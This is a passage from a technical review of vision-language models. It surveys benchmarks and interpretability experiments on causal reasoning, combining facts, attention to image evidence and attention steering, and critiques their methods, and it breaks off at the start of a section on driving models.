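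GPT-5.1 judged whether each answer identified the right objects ($L_1$), the physical mechanism ($L_2$) and the outcome ($L_3$), giving each a 1 or a 0. The score is

$$\text{DCR} = \frac{L_1 + L_1L_2 + L_1L_2L_3}{3}$$

so an answer with the right outcome but the wrong objects gets nothing. The table shows four of the 14 models and the average for all of them.

| Model | No constraint | Symbols | Location | False claim | Few words |
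|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 77.0% | 75.5% | 97.7% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.7% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 95.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 48.6% | 37.6% | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5% | 43.6% | 20.2% | 90.4% | 53.0% |
| Average of 14 models | 77.3% | 54.4% | 41.9% | 90.2% | 54.4% |

Without constraints, the best models usually name the right objects, mechanism and outcome in an everyday scene. Adding constraints reveals differences between models that otherwise score alike. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash matches GPT-5.5 on ordinary questions but falls almost 38 points behind when it must also give a location. On average, the constraints lower scores most for predicting the result of an intervention (22.3 points) and least for finding a cause (12.7 points).

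A control experiment suggests that part of this drop does not reflect weaker causal reasoning. Five models received the image, the constrained question and a text containing the correct answer. Their average score on the location version rose from 47.0% to only 58.0%, far below the 81.6% they got on ordinary questions without the text. InternVL3-38B scored 34% with the answer supplied, compared with 68% on ordinary questions without it. A model given the answer doesn't need to work out the cause, so most of the remaining loss must come from the demands of the task.

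When models were given the answer, their scores on the symbol and short versions came close to their scores on ordinary questions. *CCRV-Bench* takes this as evidence that some of the original drop in scores came from constructing the causal content. That may be true, but the answer supplied in the symbol version was already written in symbols, so a model could have copied it.

All 14 models did better with the false claim than without it, although general instructions to reason step by step didn't help the four models tested with them. A specific claim about the man and the frisbee points the model to the relation it should check, so the model may have less to work out about what is relevant than it did with the original question. However, the scoring also gives credit for rejecting the claim, and every claim is false. A test with some true claims would show whether the models were checking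 the picture or just rejecting any claim they were asked to doubt.

Three people scored 280 of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and their scores changed one of the main findings. GPT-5.1 had given lower scores than the human majority in every condition, by 25 points on the location version. In the human scores, the location version lowered performance by 14 points, compared with about 27 for symbols and for short answers. So the location constraint may not be the most damaging one, contrary to the automatic scores, though people scored only 56 answers per condition.

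### Naming a cause and responding to it

*CCRV-Bench* does include one intervention on the input, removing the image. Five models' average score on the ordinary questions then fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. This drop exaggerates how much the models rely on the image, because the scoring rule gives no credit for a correct outcome if the answer doesn't identify the objects. Counted separately, correct outcomes fell from 84% to 56%, so the models still predicted about two-thirds as many outcomes correctly without the image. That is not far below the 70 to 80% of accuracy that Asadi and colleagues found models kept on standard benchmarks.

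Removing the whole image can't show which part of it mattered, and none of these benchmarks tests whether editing the named cause changes the answer. Hoang and Hasan describe chain scores as a measure of faithfulness, but their judges compared the chains with the photograph, its captions and common sense, not with evidence of what had influenced the model's answer. A high chain score therefore shows that a model can write a plausible explanation in another format. Gemini 2.5 Flash might write an excellent chain about wind and umbrellas and still base its answer on the question alone, since the question already mentions both.

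ViLCaR's results have the same limitation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 76% of the questions correctly with an attribution score of only 0.458, which Pratama and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. But the model may equally have used the wedding dress without mentioning it, or mentioned it in words that the similarity score missed. A model could also list a dress and a cake as evidence because they are typical of weddings, even if the word "married" in the question had prompted its "yes". Both possibilities are plausible, because in *Counterfactual Tests* the objects that models mentioned were only weakly related to those that affected their answers. The same uncertainty applies to the reasons that driving models give for their actions.

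Measuring selectivity, as in the wet-road example, could distinguish these cases. For the wedding photograph, one edit would put the couple in everyday clothes and remove the cake, since the wedding clothes or the cake alone might be enough to support "yes". A second edit would change only the chairs.

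## Reading every fact correctly and choosing wrongly

In most of the tests so far, a model could fail because it didn't work out which facts mattered. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, built a task whose prompt states which facts count and what conditions they must meet. VLMs still mostly fail, which suggests that they have trouble combining facts, not just finding the relevant ones.

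Each problem is a picture of two, four, six or eight cards. Each card gives an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. The model has to choose three items (or both, when there are only two) that stay within cost and weight limits, include a given colour, don't include too many of one type, and are all compatible with one another. Exactly one set meets every condition. Eight cards allow 56 sets of three, so guessing would be right 1.8% of the time.

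Dai and colleagues first checked whether the models could read the cards. With one card in view at a time, seven of the eight models read every field of all 8,000 cards correctly, and InternVL3-8B made a mistake on one card. A full grid is harder to read, so four of the models also answered the same questions with all the cards in view. For these models, Dai and colleagues could calculate

$$P(\text{valid selection} \mid \text{every fact in the grid read correctly}),$$

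which counts only the problems where the model had answered every reading question correctly. These are the results with eight cards, from 400 problems.

| Model | Read the whole grid correctly | Valid selections from the picture | Valid selections when the grid was read correctly | Valid selections from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.5% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 12.3% | – | 19.3% |
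| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | – | 18.5% | – | 28.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 35.5% | 10.3% | 10.6% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 12.5% | – | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 19.8% | – | 33.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.0% | 4.8% | 1 of 8 | 15.3% |

Excluding problems where a model misread a fact hardly changes the success rate, so misreading can't explain most of the failures. However, the reading questions and the selection are separate runs, so a model that can report a price when asked may still lose track of it while choosing. Giving the same facts as text helps seven of the eight models, but even Gemma-3-27B then gets only a third of the problems right. Larger models do better within each family, though every model gets less than a fifth of the selections right from the picture.

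### Finding cards and combining them

The models can also find the right cards if the prompt describes them. In a control experiment, Dai and colleagues replaced the conditions with a description of each card in the solution, such as "cost=13", and asked for the cards' names. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right set 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.25% when it had to choose the set itself. Gemma-3-12B had almost the same two scores. Locating something in a crowded picture is generally no longer hard for the best models. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026), GPT-4o did no better than guessing when a display held 32 items, but both frontier models in the study were 98% accurate.

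Another experiment kept only some of the conditions. Dropping conditions also makes more sets valid, so the table includes the score expected from guessing with eight cards, calculated from the published counts of valid sets.

| Conditions kept | Valid sets out of 56, on average | Guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Range for four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 95% | 90–96% |
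| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 50% | 37–56% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 30% | 12–48% |
| All | 1 | 2% | 13% | 6–14% |

Assuming Qwen2.5-VL-7B guessed on every problem it did not solve, it solved 86% of the problems about colour and type, 31% of those about cost and weight, and 25% of those about compatibility. The colour and type conditions require little more than checking cards one by one. The others depend on combinations of cards, since whether a price is too high depends on the other two prices, and compatibility is a relation between two cards. The models do badly on these conditions even when a problem has only one kind of condition to satisfy.

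Dai and colleagues found a similar gap in a route-finding task. Each card shows a one-way link between two places and its cost, and the model has to find the cheapest route from A to H. Four models read all 16,000 cards correctly when shown them one at a time. With 16 cards in the picture, they found the cheapest route between 13% and 43% of the time. The text version of the task raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 41% to 71% but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 39% to 28%.

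A model could solve this task by taking the three lowest-cost links and putting them in order, because the correct route always had three links and every other link cost more than the whole route. Those three links were also always numbered 01 to 03. These cues should have made the task easier, so the scores probably overstate how well the models find routes. A stricter version with random numbering and overlapping costs produced the same gap between reading and choosing.

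### What the internal states contain

To see what a model has computed before it answers, Dai and colleagues trained probes on its internal state at the last token of the card-selection prompt. One probe predicted whether the coming answer would be valid, and others predicted whether a particular card belonged to the correct set. They were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. With eight cards in the picture, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.73 for whether a card belonged, but only 0.52 to 0.61 for whether the answer would be valid.

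The internal state therefore contains some information about the solution, but this doesn't mean that the model solved the problem and then gave the wrong answer. The probe is trained on the correct solutions and can use anything that correlates with them. A cheap, light card with many compatible partners is more likely to belong to the solution, so a probe might do fairly well from the facts about each card alone. Its separate predictions for eight cards also may not form a set that stays within budget.

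A model's internal state can contain the complete solution without affecting its answer. With the five-legged animals, a probe could detect the extra leg, but the model still answered "four".

Dai and colleagues therefore changed the internal states directly. They started by altering one card outside the solution so that it looked cheap, light and of the required colour. The card was still incompatible with the other items, so the correct answer stayed the same. In 100 four-card problems, this edit alone cut Gemma-3-12B's correct selections from 67 to 20 and InternVL3-8B's from 78 to 19. Guessing would get 25.

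They then took problems that a model got right before the edit but wrong after it. While the model processed the edited picture, they replaced its internal states at one layer with those from its run on the original picture. As a control, they used states from an unrelated problem. The table shows how often this produced a valid answer for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 four-card problems.

| Layer (0 to 35) | States from the original picture | States from an unrelated problem |
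|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 0% |
| 24 | 88% | – |
| 27 | 3% | 2% |

The result at layer 0 is unsurprising, because replacing everything that early is almost the same as giving the model the original picture. The sudden drop between layers 24 and 27 is more informative. By layer 27, the necessary information from the prompt has presumably reached the answer tokens, so changing the prompt's states no longer matters.

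Replacing only the image positions worked well in the early layers, while replacing only the text positions worked only in later layers. At layer 24, replacing either group alone beat the control by 36 or 37 percentage points, and replacing both beat it by 88. This suggests that information from the picture has partly moved into the text positions by that layer.

The replacement corrects an answer by inserting states from a successful run. It can show where the answer can still be changed, but not that the failed run contained the right answer and did not use it.

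### Letting the model work it out first

In the main experiments, models had to give only the answer, in a fixed format. They had to choose three cards without writing down any sums, which would be hard for a person too. The task is a combinatorial search, and a model is much more likely to complete it if it can write out intermediate steps.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 195 of the eight-card problems with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a newer open model. Only 5.6% of its selections were valid when it answered immediately, compared with 48.2% when it first reasoned through the cards and conditions.

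They conclude that a sizeable integration gap survives, since more than half of the answers were still invalid. But only 104 of the 195 replies contained a final answer in a usable format, and 94 of those were valid. The model was therefore right about 90% of the time when it gave a usable answer. The other 91 problems may have been harder, so 90% is probably too high an estimate of its ability, but most of the remaining failures were failures to deliver an answer at all. (The version of the model trained to think at length ran out of tokens on every problem, so its score of almost zero says little about its reasoning.)

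Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better when it copied all eight cards into a table before choosing (10.5%, compared with 11.8%). When Dai and colleagues gave its tables to a short program that tries every set, 96.8% of the program's selections were valid. The same method raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 14% to 89.5%. Gemma-3-4B got only 0.5%, because it nearly always left cards out of the table.

Gemma-3-12B copied every field of the cards correctly into its tables in only 61.5% of the eight-card problems, well below its 89.5% success rate with the program. Many of its copying errors were in facts that weren't relevant to the decision.

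These results make search the main explanation for the low scores with eight cards. Longer reasoning helps on image questions more generally. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), it raised accuracy for all 13 open models that had a thinking mode. But it can't make up for misreading the picture. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL counting problems about graphs. A larger thinking budget helped a lot when the graph was given as text, but accuracy on diagrams of grid-shaped graphs never rose above about 2%, because the model could hardly ever transcribe them correctly.

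### Combining skills learned separately

Reasoning before answering doesn't always close the gap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B to add up the areas of shapes with labelled dimensions and to find the shape on a grid closest to a given one. They then tested the models on a task that combines the two skills by asking for the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their training included no examples of the combined task.

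Li and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own solutions and gets a reward for correct answers. The results below are for the 7B model on the combined task.

| Training on the separate skills | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 13.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.2% | 7.2% |
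| Reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 31.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with captions and step rewards | – | 52.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model was nearly perfect on each skill alone but had lost almost all its ability to combine them in text. It may have learned two fixed procedures and applied one of them to each question. Reinforcement learning worked well in text but much less well with images.

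Weakness in the separate skills explains only part of that shortfall. After reinforcement learning on images, the 7B model scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If the combined task only required both skills to succeed independently, the model would score about 62%, twice what it achieved. This estimate is rough but probably not too high, because the combined task involves the areas of only two shapes, while the area task involved up to six.

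In the last row of the table, the model also has to describe the picture before reasoning about it and receives a reward for correct intermediate steps. The description alone slightly lowered the combined score, to 28.0%, and the step rewards alone raised it to 39.6%. Together, the two changes raised it to 52.8%, fairly close to the 65% that the model's separate skills would then predict. Training therefore closed much of the gap, at least for simple drawn shapes, where a program can check each step.

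### The same rule with more objects

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, kept the rule fixed and changed the pictures. In one task, each picture shows a row of handwritten zeros and ones, and the model must give their XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 three-digit pictures. It scored 99.8% on new three-digit pictures, but 46.6% on pictures with five digits and 52.0% on pictures with seven. Guessing would score 50%.

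Three binary digits have only eight possible arrangements, so the model could have scored 99.8% by memorising the answer to each one. The score is therefore not good evidence that it learned the rule. Turning the digits red or rotating them by ten degrees hardly lowered the score, which is consistent with memorisation because the same eight answers still apply.

Misreading the longer rows explains only a small part of the failure. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model just to name the digits, again using pictures with three. It then named all five digits correctly in 88% of the five-digit pictures. With an exact program to apply the rule to the digits it named, 91% of the answers were correct with five digits and 84% with seven. (Two misread digits can cancel out, so the answer can be right when the reading is wrong.)

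The failure depends on both the rule and the model. In another task, the model must say whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. After training on three objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with three objects to 58% with seven, but InternVL3.5-8B still scored 98%. On XOR, InternVL3.5-8B did no better than guessing with more than three digits. Chen and colleagues trained both models to answer directly, so neither could count the ones in writing first. As with the cards, this makes the test harsher than necessary.

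### Composition, relevance or search

The XOR results are the clearest evidence that models can fail at combining facts, not just at finding the ones that matter. Changing any digit changes the answer, so there is nothing irrelevant to filter out. The model can read the digits and the prompt states the rule, but the model still fails to put them together. Caption-matching tests had shown that contrastive models are poor at combining parts, and the XOR results show the same weakness in generative models, at least small open ones.

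Letting the model reason in writing or call a solver should mostly remove failures of search, as it did with the cards, but not failures of composition, because someone still has to work out how the facts fit together before a solver can start. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the program already had the conditions in a form it could use. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), the model has to write the solver's code itself, using information spread across text and pictures. The benchmark has 780 problems, such as planning routes and schedules, and models often write code that looks executable but describes the wrong problem. Li and colleagues' image results also point to composition, since the models they tested did reason before answering and the combined task needs little search.

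It is less clear how much of this applies to the best current models, because the models in the card, shape and XOR experiments all have at most 32 billion parameters. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) used a similar conditional measure on 209 picture puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each model described the puzzle and then solved it. The strongest of the five models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still failed about 9 to 12% of the puzzles whose descriptions a judge had rated correct. This gap is much smaller, and the errors may not be failures to combine facts, because these puzzles also require the model to discover the rule.

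Difficulty identifying what is relevant also contributes to the card failures. The prompt specifies which kinds of fact count, but the model still has to work out which cards can be ruled out, and an irrelevant change can easily sway it, as the bargain card shows. Longer reasoning may help less with this than with search. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested language models on text questions in which a constraint either applied or had been removed. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 got at most 22% of the questions right when the constraint had been removed. Their bias towards applying it was smaller without thinking, and raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens made almost no difference.

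## Attending to the right region and answering wrongly

Several studies of open models have found wrong answers even when the model's attention weights were high on the relevant image patches. A model may also answer wrongly because it never picks out the part of the image that matters. Attention weights seem to offer a direct check for this. If they are low on the relevant patches when the model answers wrongly, raising them might correct the answer.

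### Measuring attention to a region

Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head has its own attention weights. To map attention over an image, researchers typically take the last token before the answer, average its attention weights across the heads of a layer, and keep the weights on the image patches. They then compare this map with a box that people drew around the evidence.

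Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, use a relative measure. For a group of tokens $G$ in an input of $n$ tokens, where token $i$ has weight $a_i$, it is

$$\text{relative attention}(G) = \frac{\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} a_i}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i}$$

The value can be high even when most of the attention goes outside the group. Suppose an image has 500 patches, and the 10 that contain the evidence receive 6% of the attention on the image. Those 10 patches average three times as much attention as image patches overall, but the other 94% goes elsewhere in the image.

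A high weight isn't proof of influence either. Attention adds the following to the state of token $i$:

$$\sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, W^{(h)} x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the state of token $j$, $\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it, and the matrix $W^{(h)}$ determines what the head passes on. A head could give a pedestrian's patches a large weight and pass on only that they are bright. The patches may also contain information about other parts of the scene, such as the wet road, because the image encoder has already mixed information between them. And later layers can outweigh whatever attention contributes.

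In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether focused attention predicts a correct answer in three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. Across 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with how scattered the attention was, so focused attention did not predict accuracy. But masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, so both models needed information from those patches.

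In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report that the patches with the most influence on the output often lie outside the object in question. In CLIP, the correlation between a patch's influence and its overlap with the object was only 0.062. But their overlap score is a poor measure of location because it divides the shared area by the combined area. A patch entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores 0.05. Their main example of an influential patch with little overlap scored 0.049, so it may have been inside the object.

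### Evidence attended to, answer wrong

Liu and colleagues studied vision-language models' attention on VisualCoT, a dataset in which people marked the part of each image that supports the answer. Early layers attended mostly to the text of the question. Deeper layers (roughly 16 to 26 in their examples) concentrated on small regions of the image, usually the marked ones. In several model families, the deeper layers gave the marked patches more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. In one such case, a model linked "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in its training text.

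The phrase "seeing but not believing" overstates these results. A model that attends strongly to a line of small print has located the line but may be unable to read it. The results are also averages over all wrong answers, so they don't show the share of errors in which the model had located the evidence.

The second half of the study tests a remedy called Visual Evidence Augmentation. About 100 marked examples are enough to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. For a new question, the method runs the model once, turns the attention in those layers into a smooth map, and multiplies the brightness of each pixel by

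$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,e$$

where $e$ is the value of the map at that pixel and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Areas with almost no attention lose about half their brightness. The model then answers from the altered picture.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of darkening the image on eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 families. The models answered questions about text in documents, receipts, infographics and photographs. Darkening raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from about 64% by an average of 5.67 percentage points, which removed roughly a sixth of the errors. The gains ranged from 3.6 to 11.1 points. Just telling the models to attend to the evidence added about 0.1 points.

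The four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models had to use maps from Qwen2.5-VL because of a memory problem. The largest gain, for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore does not show that this model had located the evidence itself. The four models that used maps from their own family gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

### Pages of text

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Magnifying What Matters*, found the same separation in text rendered as images, a format developers use to fit long documents into a model's limited context. Their main dataset, HotpotQA, is a better test of whether a model can identify relevant content than most questions about photographs. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs on a page that also contains eight irrelevant ones. The model has to work out which paragraphs matter, whereas a question about the colour of a traffic light already names the object.

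The study covers Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a version of the GLM model trained to read rendered pages. In the first half of the layers, the models attended to the evidence about as much as to the rest of the page. From the middle layers on, they attended to the evidence much more, and this was nearly as true when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly.

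Zeng and colleagues then drew the annotated evidence 1.5 times larger and left the other text at its original size. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. The change corrected 219 answers, about a third of the original errors, but made 55 correct answers wrong. The other 466 questions were answered wrongly both times.

They take this as a sign that the model located the evidence but failed to use it. But the font size was only 9 pixels, and larger letters are easier to read. As a control, they enlarged the whole page until it used as many tokens as a page with only selected words enlarged, and this helped little. That control is weak because 9% more tokens makes the letters only about 4% larger.

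Another of their experiments is more convincing. Qwen3-VL-8B's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 67.0 when the page held only the two relevant paragraphs to 39.4 when it also held the eight irrelevant ones. Legibility can't explain the drop if the font size stayed the same. The irrelevant text interfered with the answer even though the evidence received more attention.

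Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026), in *InCue*, separated the effect of attention from that of detail more cleanly by giving LLaVA-1.5-7B a second copy of the vectors it already had for the relevant region of a photograph. The copy added no detail, but accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for copying the same number of vectors from the whole image. A second copy increases the region's share of the attention, and raising the attention weights directly had a similar effect. So a region can get more attention than its surroundings and still get too little, as in the example of the 10 patches with 6% of the attention.

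### Missing information and unused information

A model can answer wrongly because it never encoded the necessary information or because it encoded the information but failed to use it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate how many errors are of each kind. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs.

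The probe looks for evidence of both the object and its attribute. For the object, it uses attention from the object's name to the image. For the attribute, it passes the states of the object's patches through the model's output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. It then checks how highly the right word ranks against the alternatives. The patches come before the question in the input, so their states can't depend on the question. Over all test cases, the probe had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

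The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since it can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the true share of errors with unused evidence, $\mu$. They add noise to the object, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and run the probe again:

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds no evidence} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe finds no evidence after noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

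For LLaVA, the numerator is 15.6%, and the published bound implies that the denominator is about 69%. If the probe also reports "no evidence" in at least 69% of the cases where the information really is missing, those cases make up at most 15.6/69, or 22.5%, of the errors, and at least 77.5% of the errors involve unused evidence. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The bound depends on that assumption about the probe, which nobody can check directly because the true state can't be observed. The probe also tests only whether the right attribute has enough support, not whether it has more support than the model's wrong answer. The dataset labels beige as white and tan as brown. If a model calls a beige wall brown, its patches may support both words, and the probe could count a borderline colour as unused evidence. The shares may therefore be too high, though borderline cases would have to be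 very common to reverse the result.

Attention from an object's name distinguished its region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00 for LLaVA and 0.96 for Qwen. Attention from the attribute words identified the correct attribute much less reliably, with AUCs between 0.67 and 0.83.

Veikherman and colleagues then multiplied the attention on the annotated object by about 7.4 at every layer and rescaled the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't, which supports the distinction. It also made 4.74% of the right answers wrong. LLaVA got 39.2% of the questions wrong without this change, so at these rates its accuracy would rise by about 6 points. About three-quarters of the errors attributed to unused evidence remained even with the correct region supplied.

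### Cutting attention to the objects a question needs

Attention knockout tests influence by blocking a connection and measuring the effect on the answer. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, applied it to GQA, a dataset that breaks each question into operations and marks the objects involved. They could therefore block only the patches that a question needs. If $B$ is the set of those patches and $\alpha_j$ the attention from the answer position to token $j$, the new weights are

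$$\tilde{\alpha}_j = \begin{cases} 0 & j \in B \\ \dfrac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{k \in B} \alpha_k} & j \notin B \end{cases}$$

If the object had 10% of the attention, each of the other weights grows by a ninth. Gupta and colleagues did this one layer at a time and recorded the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. In a second intervention, they replaced the states of the object's patches with the average state of all patches in the image. This also removes information that would have reached the answer indirectly, through other tokens.

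The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 questions per operation. The first figure in each pair is for questions the model originally answered correctly, and the second is for questions it got wrong. A fall of 0.98 reduces the correct answer's probability to about 38% of its earlier value, and a fall of 0.07 reduces it to 93%.

| Operation | Accuracy | Fall when the object's patches are averaged out | Fall when direct attention is cut |
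|---|---|---|---|
| Select an object | 60.4% | 0.98 / 0.49 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| Relate it to another | 44.8% | 0.89 / 1.12 | 0.16 / 0.30 |
| Verify a property or relation | 86.4% | 1.13 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Query an attribute | 67.4% | 0.92 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Check that something exists | 82.5% | 1.15 / 0.78 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Choose between alternatives | 89.4% | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
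| Filter by attribute | 90.0% | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.15 |

For selection, correct answers depended on the object's patches about twice as much as wrong ones, which suggests that the model often failed to locate or encode the object when it answered wrongly. For verification and attribute queries, both correct and wrong answers depended strongly on those patches, so the errors probably arise after the model has found the object.

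When Gupta and colleagues cut attention to the object, the probability of the correct answer fell even where the model got the question wrong, so the object had been supporting the correct answer. This is evidence against their interpretation of the reversed pattern for relations as over-reliance, and against their conclusion that access to the right visual information harms the answer.

Cutting direct attention has small effects partly because information can still reach the answer through the words of the question, or at another layer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also notes that knockout measures the damage from blocking a path, not whether the model normally uses it. Replacing internal states with those from another image, as Dai and colleagues did with the cards, tests normal use more directly.

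For choosing and filtering, the answer depended little on the object's patches, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to language priors. As further evidence, they report that when they replaced the images with plain grey or random noise, the model kept 66.4% of its accuracy on filtering and 51.1% on choosing, compared with 43.3% on verification and 32.0% on relations.

Like the mirage scores, these figures need a correction for guessing. A typical choosing question is "Is the chain black or yellow?" The model kept 51.1% of its 89.4% accuracy on these questions, so it got 46% right, which is no better than chance. It got 60% right on filtering questions, which may reflect some use of priors. Cutting direct attention also reduced the correct answer's probability more for choosing than for selection or verification, so the model was evidently using the image.

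The breakdown by operation may not apply to other models. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the interventions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the differences between right and wrong answers disappeared for selection and relations.

### What redirecting attention can fix

Some errors do come from too little attention to the image. *Tinted Frames* (2026) compares open-ended questions with versions that constrain the form of the answer. The constrained versions reduced models' attention to the image, and restoring that attention to its level on the open-ended questions recovered accuracy.

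*InCue* multiplies the model's attention map by a second map, which shows where small changes to the image vectors would most affect the model's uncertainty about the answer. Over about six steps, it adjusts the image vectors to move attention towards regions where both maps are high. The table compares its gains with those from highlighting and enlarging the evidence.

| Method | How it finds the region | Model and test | Before | After |
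|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the rest (Liu and colleagues) | Model's attention | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, text in images | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Enlarge evidence (Zeng and colleagues) | Annotation | Qwen3-VL-8B, HotpotQA | 31.5% | 47.9% |
| Enlarge the most attended words (Zeng and colleagues) | Model's attention | Qwen3-VL-8B, HotpotQA | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| Steer attention (Wu and colleagues) | Attention and uncertainty | InternVL3-8B, small details (V\*) | 70.7% | 79.6% |
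| Steer attention (Wu and colleagues) | Attention and uncertainty | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three tests of fine detail | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Steer attention (Wu and colleagues) | Attention and uncertainty | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight general tests | 74.4% | 75.7% |

(The two HotpotQA rows use slightly different scoring rules.)

The gains are mostly small, and the results on fine detail use the best setting for each test. Alzahrani and colleagues got a similarly small gain by raising attention to the altered parts of animals and objects.

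When the model receives a heavily compressed image, extra detail helps more than better attention. With images limited to 576 tokens, steering attention raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the three tests of fine detail from 53.7% to 58.5%. Adding an enlarged crop from the original image, with the crop settings tuned for each test, raised it to 66.8%.

Highlighting can also remove information the model needs. Darkening the rest of the image worked on ordinary pictures with text, but on rendered pages it hardly helped and sometimes lowered scores, presumably because the model also has to read the surrounding text. *SAGE* (2026), which describes another steering method, reports a failure in which an unstable estimate of the region directed attention to irrelevant patches.

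An intervention may also come too late in the model's computation. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) made equally strong edits to the visual information at successive layers of six models with up to 34 billion parameters. Edits before a certain depth changed the output 14 to 26 times as much as edits after it. Darkening or enlarging parts of the picture avoids this problem because the change is present from the first layer.

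Zhou and colleagues also tested contrastive decoding, which runs the model a second time without the visual information and subtracts the second run's scores from the first's. If the image shows a yellow bus, the subtraction helps when the second run favors "red" but hurts when it favors "yellow". Applying the method to every attribute question lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.9 points in three models. Applying it only where separate calibration data supported it raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

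Training can correct errors without concentrating attention much. In one example from *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B had to compare two images. After training, it answered correctly, and its attention to the relevant region of the first image rose from 1.1% to 4.8% in one trained version and 7.2% in another. But its attention to the first image as a whole also rose, from 16% to more than 50%, so the region's share of that attention rose only from 7% to between 9.5% and 13%.

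Wu and colleagues examined cases where steering moved the model's attention to the right place but the answer was still wrong. In some, the object was so small that the image vectors no longer contained the necessary detail. In others, the model followed its prior and called a fire hydrant red or a tablecloth white despite attending to it. In a third group, the model began with a confident wrong answer, and steering made the right one more probable, but not enough to change the answer.

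Methods that rely on the model's own attention are also limited when the model uses a shortcut. If the wet-road model attended mainly to puddles, highlighting the regions it attended to most would darken the pedestrian.

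## Deciding how to drive

Driving allows a more direct test of relevance identification than questions about photographs, because some object or signal should usually cause the car's actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM extended to output actions. A driving VLA outputs a trajectory, a series of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Many of these models first write a reason, such as stopping for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. An experimenter can therefore change either the pedestrian or the stated reason and check whether the trajectory changes.

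### Braking because the brake light is on

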